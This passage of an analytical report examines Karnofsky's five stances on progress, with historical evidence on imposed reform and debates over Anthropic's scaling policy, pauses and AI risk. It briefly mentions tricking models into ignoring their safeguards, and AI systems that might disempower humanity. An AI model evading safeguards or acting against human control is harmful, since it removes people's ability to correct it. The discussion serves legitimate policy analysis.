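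Larks agreed that slowing down was not necessarily best, and acknowledged an argument that going faster would make the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner builds on a model by the economist Charles Jones to argue that people become willing to spend more on safety as they grow richer. Schmidt and Juijn also consider the worry that faster growth leaves less time to make new technologies safe, and find it hard to say how much weight each argument deserves.

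Knoche is right about the metaphor, but his point applies to all five stances, and Karnofsky regards this openness as one of the scheme's attractions. Larks's objection still stands. Most of Karnofsky's reasons for rejecting anchoring are reasons to reject nostalgia, and how good the 1980s were doesn't matter to someone who wants to reach the same destination later and more safely. Karnofsky's claim that rapid change will continue whatever anyone does is more relevant, because it suggests that slowing down may be impossible. Yet he also sympathises with delaying particular dangerous technologies until protective ones exist, so he must think some slowing is possible.

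Karnofsky could reply that such a delay is already steering. That reply works if people know which technology to delay. Slowing down requires less knowledge, only a good reason to think danger is close, and forecasters have been better at predicting the general direction of events than the details. So slowing down may be most useful when people don't know enough to steer.

This objection is stronger than the first two. Someone who wants a pause followed by more progress would probably have to answer no to rowing in Karnofsky's grid, and could be grouped with people who never want to move. Karnofsky partly recognises the problem, since he exempts the "caution" frame for advanced AI from his verdict on anchoring. It would be clearer to ask separately how fast the ship should go and whether it should turn back.

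### Can a mutiny work?

Karnofsky had complained that mutineers offer few specific proposals, and readers supplied some. Peter Gebauer mentioned the Catalan Integral Cooperative, the self-governing region of Rojava in northern Syria, and participatory economics, a fairly detailed blueprint for a different society. Another reader suggested right-wing versions of mutiny, including anarcho-capitalism, which would replace the state with private services, and futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's plan to let betting markets choose policies. An anarcho-capitalist could easily favour both rowing and mutiny, a combination Karnofsky didn't name.

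David Manheim said nobody had ever produced a workable plan for a utopia, and he thought the plan would be the easiest part. He compared radical reform without revolution to rebuilding a bicycle into a motorcycle without stopping. Revolutionaries, in his comparison, smash the bicycle first and hope to make the new parts from a diagram. He rated their chances "somewhere between never-before-done and impossible".

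Linch, another commenter, answered with *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011), which compared 19 German territories after the French Revolution. The French, or rulers they installed, governed eight of these for 3 to 19 years. They abolished guilds and serfdom, began to dismantle feudal landholding, and brought in a civil code that made people equal before the law. Because France chose territories for military and ideological reasons rather than for their economic prospects, the economists treated the occupation as something close to an experiment. They measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000.

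These are the averages for the 13 territories west of the river Elbe, which they considered the fairest comparison:

| Year | Urban share, occupied | Urban share, not occupied | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 1800 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| 1875 | 28.7% | 22.2% | 6.5 |
| 1900 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 8.0 |

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that 19 years of French rule was associated with about 12 percentage points more urbanisation by 1900. They suggest that the reforms lasted because the French changed many things at once and weakened the local elites who might have reversed them, but they have no evidence for this explanation. They also warn that the benefits are statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis, and that the occupation caused a great deal of suffering. Another reason for caution is that the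 gap in the table was already 3.3 points in 1800, when even the earliest reforms were only about five years old.

Later researchers disagree about whether the reforms helped at all. Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, corrected 31 of the 57 dates on which the result depends. With their dates, the main reforms had been in force by 1850 for an average of 32.8 years in the occupied territories, 28.5 in the unoccupied west and 32.0 in the unoccupied east. Differences this small could hardly explain much, and Kopsidis and Bromley credit coal instead.

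In *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, Edwards (2021) reanalysed the original figures with a method better suited to so few territories. For 19 years of French rule, his results imply a plausible effect on urbanisation by 1900 of anywhere from 33 points less to 41 points more. This range is too wide to establish a benefit or rule out harm. In more detailed records from Prussian counties, he found no favourable effect once he allowed for the west having been more advanced than the east before the French arrived.

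The best evidence on the other side concerns inventions. Donges, Meier and Silva (2021), in *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation*, found that around 1900 the counties occupied longest had more than twice as many patents per person as unoccupied ones. The difference remained when they allowed for literacy, migration and several other possible causes. They also point out that Prussia had wanted Saxony as its reward for fighting France, because Saxony seemed richer, but had to settle for the Rhineland and Westphalia, which later became more innovative.

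The economic benefit is therefore still disputed. But the Rhineland clearly went through sweeping reform without collapsing, so "impossible" is too strong.

Manheim instead answered that the French were importing systems "after a decade of checking that they worked". He thought this supported learning from other countries, but not mutiny. The distinction is important, though "a decade" is a slight overstatement. The French abolished guilds and lords' privileges in the Rhineland between 1795 and 1798, less than ten years after their own revolution began. Someone also had to create these institutions before anyone could import them, and in this case it was revolutionaries.

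Scott Alexander, whose summary of the study Linch had quoted, raised another doubt in *The Consequences Of Radical Reform* on Astral Codex Ten. In his view, breaking up guilds and opening trades to newcomers were fairly obviously good ideas, so the lesson may be only that "capitalism works better than not-capitalism". In Karnofsky's terms, the French used a mutineer's methods for a rower's goals, which is little encouragement to people who hope to abolish private property.

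Knoche proposed the American Revolution as a successful mutiny. Larks replied that it was like a mutiny whose leaders stayed on the old captain's course, because the Americans kept a great deal, including English common law, and people still argue in American courts about the relevance of a statute from 1328. Matthew Barnett thought this exaggerated how conservative the revolution was, because it produced one of the first modern constitutional democracies and directly inspired the French. Manheim accepted the case as slight evidence against him, or at least evidence that smaller revolutions fail less often. Knoche agreed that mutinies go wrong more often than not.

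Knoche also counted the revolutions that swept Eastern Europe and led to the end of the Soviet Union, though he noted that those countries had needed them only because of an earlier mutiny, the Bolsheviks'. He also cited Japan's Meiji Restoration. After the United States forced Japan to open up in 1853, the Japanese overthrew the shogun (their military ruler), restored the emperor, and industrialized an almost medieval economy in less than a century. Knoche called the Restoration a combination of mutiny, steering and rowing, which fits Klein's view that the stances aren't rival camps. Manheim replied that great improvements depend on a clear vision people can put into practice, which most mutinies lack.

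Much of this dispute is about what counts as a mutiny. On the ship, it means challenging the purpose of the voyage and the people in command, and the American rebels at least challenged the people in command. When Karnofsky turns to the world, he reserves the word for changes as drastic as abolishing private property. He therefore judges the record of mutiny without counting successful revolutions such as the American one. He may still be right to reject the abolition of private property, but that judgment applies to only one kind of mutiny.

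### Changing who decides

Riikka Ajantaival objected that Karnofsky had tied a reasonable question to a radical answer. People can ask who runs the ship, and how they make decisions, without wanting a revolution. Someone who cares about the destination could steer towards the best one visible today, or try to ensure that the people steering in future are capable, well informed and want what is best for everyone. The second approach is more attractive if there are several major crossroads ahead, as Ajantaival expected, because a better way of deciding would help at each of them. Rules and incentives that keep pushing the ship off course could also undo a good decision made at the first crossroads.

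In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) defend a similar idea they call institutional longtermism. They argue that the usual case for longtermism is more robust when applied to institutions than to individual action, and that people who shape institutions should treat the long-run future as a key moral priority. Some of the reforms they have in mind are urgent, while others can be pursued patiently.

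Karnofsky would probably welcome much of this. He quotes with approval Rob Wiblin, who is keen to "tinker with government or economic systems to make them work better". But none of the five stances describes that work. Karnofsky identifies mutiny by its concern with command, then rejects it mainly because revolutions go badly, which leaves no category for gradual reform of command. This is the most serious flaw in the list, because his own case for steering depends on somebody being able to steer well.

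Klein's maintenance covers part of the gap, since it includes repairing the crew's ability to make decisions. Ajantaival's proposal also includes making that ability better than it has ever been. A single category for how the crew makes decisions could include both, though people would still disagree about which reforms are improvements and who is fit to steer.

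## How has the scheme been used in debates about effective altruism and AI?

In January 2022, two months after Karnofsky posted his essay, a biosecurity researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford applied it to effective altruism in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post is the fullest reuse of the scheme, though it keeps only two of the five stances and redefines both. The ship is the movement instead of the world. Rowing means increasing the movement's power by recruiting people, raising money and winning allies in government and industry. Steering means improving the movement's aims and carrying them out well, which includes asking whether the movement has the right people and makes decisions in the right way.

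### Steering the movement

Rowers think the movement fails if it stays too small or too weak, while steerers worry that it will grow in the wrong direction. This affects how they treat critics. Rowers tend to see even fair criticism as harmful because it can put off recruits, but steerers may welcome a flawed critique if it helps them notice a mistake.

The researcher thought the movement needed more steering, first because steering was neglected. Money and recruits were arriving quickly, and lunchtime conversations in Oxford were more often about how to carry out the movement's vision than about whether it was right. Steering would also be easier while the movement was small, since a group of similar people tends to attract more of the same. Finally, steering would help keep good people. The researcher knew a handful who had given effective altruism hundreds of hours and then left because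 they had lost faith in its direction.

The first argument depends on the field, as the researcher admitted. The researcher wanted to row hard in biosecurity, where many officials had never heard of the movement's ideas or didn't care about them. The argument about timing is more robust, because habits are hard to change in a large organisation even if nobody can say yet which ones are bad.

Most of the proposals were ways to pay for criticism, including prizes, research into how longtermism might do serious harm, and a "red team" of two to four people employed to find faults in the movement. The researcher also wanted an annual review of whether anyone had acted on the criticism, since even the best critique is worthless if nobody does. By late March 2022 there were plans for a contest for critiques and a separate red-teaming programme. These plans covered the easier part of the proposal,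 since offering a prize does not oblige anyone to change course.

Someone who expects a catastrophe from AI soon may want the movement to row as hard as it can, so that it has enough influence to act in time. That person wants to steer the world, in Karnofsky's sense, and may therefore have little patience with people who want to steer the movement. But influence is useful only if the movement is right about what to do with it, and a short deadline leaves less time to find out.

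Linch, who had also commented on Karnofsky's essay, objected that "steering" sounds too good. Karnofsky had associated effective altruism with it, so readers were already inclined to approve. Linch argued that in practice, people can't easily tell steering from the less popular stances. For example, a call to stop and reconsider longtermism could be steering or anchoring, and a call to listen to a wider range of people could be equity, or steering if diverse groups make better decisions. Some harsh public attacks on the movement came close to mutiny.

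The researcher called this a fair criticism and conceded that the post might have included some controversial views under an uncontroversial heading. It had argued for more steering in general, but the researcher also disagreed with some of the ways people were already steering. The researcher still thought the general argument had to come first, because nobody will change direction until enough people care about direction. That is reasonable, but Linch's point applies well beyond the post. Nearly everyone believes their own plan leads somewhere better, so almost any plan can be presented as steering.

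### Karnofsky inside an AI company

Writers on AI strategy rarely cite the scheme. They often talk about steering, but usually in the ordinary sense of the word. The positions below fit Karnofsky's categories more or less well, but the people who hold them do not base their arguments on those categories.

In July 2025, six months after joining Anthropic, Karnofsky explained his position in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His basic outlook had changed little since 2021. He would happily race ahead with almost any other technology and fix problems as they appeared, but he made an exception for AI because it could be only the second species able to transform the world. He rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10.

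What had changed was his method. He now thought there were ways to reduce the risk that were open only to a company competing at the frontier, meaning one that builds some of the most capable models:

- It can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to adopt. Karnofsky's example is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's method for making it harder to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.
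- It can attract staff by being responsible, which puts pressure on other companies to become more responsible too.
- It can study how powerful models behave and tell the public, whatever its competitors do.

One objection is that another strong competitor makes everyone go faster. Karnofsky replied that this would be a good argument if all the companies secretly wanted to slow down and were racing only because the others were. He thinks many of them don't believe in the risks, or don't mind them. He expects that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly but the result would be worse overall. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that this was less true around 2019, when there were few companies and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed, but said a slowdown would have been less valuable then because people would have done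 little with the extra time.

Karnofsky now wants a pause in AI development. He said that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause and require a very strong case for safety before continuing. He also sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the second of Karnofsky's mechanisms a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

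Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this works but doubts that the benefits outweigh the harms. He argues that by trying to lead, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can push others to improve without being in first place, though less strongly.

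A weak point in Karnofsky's argument is that it depends on competitors responding when Anthropic behaves responsibly but not responding much when it builds better models. Both could be true, since a company may copy whatever attracts staff without wanting to slow down. But a company that watches Anthropic closely enough to copy its safeguards will presumably notice its products too. Karnofsky's claim that competitors would race anyway does not settle the empirical question of how much Anthropic speeds them up.

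Karnofsky is also badly placed to settle the question, because he is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder and has a large financial stake in the company, as he readily acknowledges. This doesn't show that he is wrong, but he raised the same kind of doubt about wealthy advocates of rowing in 2021.

The disagreement became more concrete in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. Many people had understood earlier versions as a promise that Anthropic would pause under certain conditions, even if no other developer did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky took significant responsibility for the move away from such "hard commitments". He noted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

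GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives two reasons for the change. If Anthropic stopped alone, less responsible developers might take the lead. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The second reason has merit, because a promise that discourages honest testing can make people less safe. But Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of the commitments Anthropic abandoned was not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. The new policy depends much more on the judgement of the people in charge.

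### Other ways to divide the argument

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers a different pair of terms, "dynamism" and "stasis", from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasts "dynamism", a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, with "stasis", a world that people regulate and engineer for the sake of stability and control.

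Toner thinks this explains why critics dislike some ideas from the AI safety community, whose members are mostly fond of technology and comfortable with risk. Her main example of stasis is a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn, one of which might destroy civilisation. He suggests that preventing this could require constant surveillance of everyone. She also lists the 2023 push to license the training of frontier models, and the common assumption that fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one, would be better.

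But Toner thinks the critics are wrong to dismiss the dangers. If AI systems killed or disempowered everyone, the world would not be dynamic in any sense she cares about, however inventive its economy. The same would be true if a few people used AI to seize power. She favours measures that help many people notice and correct mistakes, such as transparency, independent audits and technologies that defend against other technologies.

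Toner's distinction divides Karnofsky's category of steering. A single international project to build AI safely and a programme to develop better defences are both steering, but the first looks like stasis to her and the second like dynamism. She is also wary of asking for a "theory of victory", which means working backwards from a desired end state. That criticism applies to steering too, because a society may do better to keep its ability to change course than to choose a destination.

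David Manheim, the sceptic about mutiny, replied that Toner had identified an important dimension but that dynamism needs some stability. Postrel wants people to make lasting commitments and build their own systems of rules. Both take time, and they become harder if technology keeps changing the situation. Manheim would therefore speed up the building of things people already understand, such as houses, power plants and transport, but be extremely cautious about a few technologies that could transform society unpredictably, including AI that is smarter than humans.

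In Karnofsky's terms, Manheim splits rowing in two. The split is useful because someone can consistently want far more housing and far less AI, which a single yes or no to rowing would miss. It is harder to apply in advance, as Manheim's own example of the car shows. Cars began as better transport, but they also let young people go where their neighbours couldn't see them, which helped change courtship and sexual morals.

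Accelerationists reject the caution itself. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argues that people can predict the near-term effects of AI much better than its effects over billions of years, and that the near-term effects include faster medical progress and much greater prosperity. The contributor would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

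With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk by ten percentage points would save 800 million lives on average, and reducing it by one point would save 80 million. The contributor estimates that during a decade's delay, nearly a billion people would die whom better medicine might have saved, or about 100 million a year. A delay would therefore have to reduce the risk by a little over one percentage point per year to be worthwhile. People who think the risk is large and that safety research is making progress could easily believe a short delay would do this.

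The calculation counts only people alive today. Longtermists usually add the future generations that extinction would prevent, which Bostrom put at far more than 10²³ lives. On that count, even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs everything else. The contributor answers that AI differs from an asteroid because AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably survive, and could build a civilisation and settle space themselves. This weakens the argument from astronomical numbers only if their civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one, which is a strong assumption to make about systems that had killed everyone.

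The contributor also argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe through wide use, as people found faults and fixed them. That is true, but society as a whole could survive those faults. One reader added that people adapt more easily to gradual change, so learning from experience is an odd reason to want AI to develop faster.

Another reader suggested speeding up specialised systems, such as AlphaFold in biology, while slowing down general-purpose models. The contributor replied that general-purpose agents are both useful and dangerous because they can do almost anything, including the work of turning a discovery into a treatment. This is a serious challenge to differential technological development, Karnofsky's main example of steering. It is easy to develop quantum-resistant encryption before quantum computers because they are separate inventions. If the same AI model is both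 the protective and the dangerous technology, neither can be developed first, and people have to work on how developers build and use the model instead.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share some of the scepticism about drastic measures without wanting to accelerate. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal but took decades to spread. They favour resilience, the ability of institutions to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm, and warn that drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. Resilience needs less foresight than steering, but it depends on change being slow enough for institutions to recover between shocks, and people worried about AI doubt that it will be.

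### Applying the scheme to Anthropic's delay

A decision by Anthropic in November 2026 is a good test of the categories. Neither the company nor its critics classified it using Karnofsky's five stances, so the classification here is this report's own.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment (making a model's behaviour match its developers' intentions) and better security against theft of the model. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He still rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but thinks companies now need to slow down as well as "steer in the right direction".

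The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time this would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, compared it with a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic said it would experiment with a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggested a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median postponement in the group's model |
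|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for the full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for the full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime, which helps explain why six weeks shrinks to a few days.

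Anchoring is the easiest label to rule out, because Amodei is not trying to keep the world as it is. He wants the benefits of advanced AI and intends to resume training in January. He is much more like Larks's driver, who brakes because danger is near.

"Slower rowing" describes what Anthropic did but exaggerates the effect. Anthropic paused briefly while others continued, and overall progress hardly slowed. If delay were the only purpose, a gain of two or three days would be close to a failure.

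Steering describes the stated purpose better. On this reading, the pause's value depends mainly on what Anthropic achieves in the six weeks. Better security could matter a lot even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later, because a developer can't control a stolen model. But the label relies on the company's account of its motives, and how the company uses its researchers is better evidence of those than the length of the delay. Among the commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. RogerDearnaley thought the delay was more than a gesture, because the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety.

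The scheme helps to separate these questions about speed and purpose, but it is much less helpful with the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland, who would both count as steerers. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small without a pause. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate such an agreement. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, raises a similar problem about the company's lead over its competitors. If Anthropic plans to race ahead and then use its lead to do alignment research, it may have less than a month to do it.

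Amodei's proposed laws also don't fit well into any of the categories. He wants independent evaluators to have roughly the access of an employee, and the government to be able to block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. These measures would change who commands the ship gradually and without a revolution, a kind of reform Karnofsky's list leaves out.

Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* offers a division that fits the case more closely. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate its risks, and restraint in developing its capabilities. The delay is a small act of restraint meant to allow some progress on safety, and the evaluators would improve the ability to evaluate risks. In these terms, Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much restraint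 safety requires.
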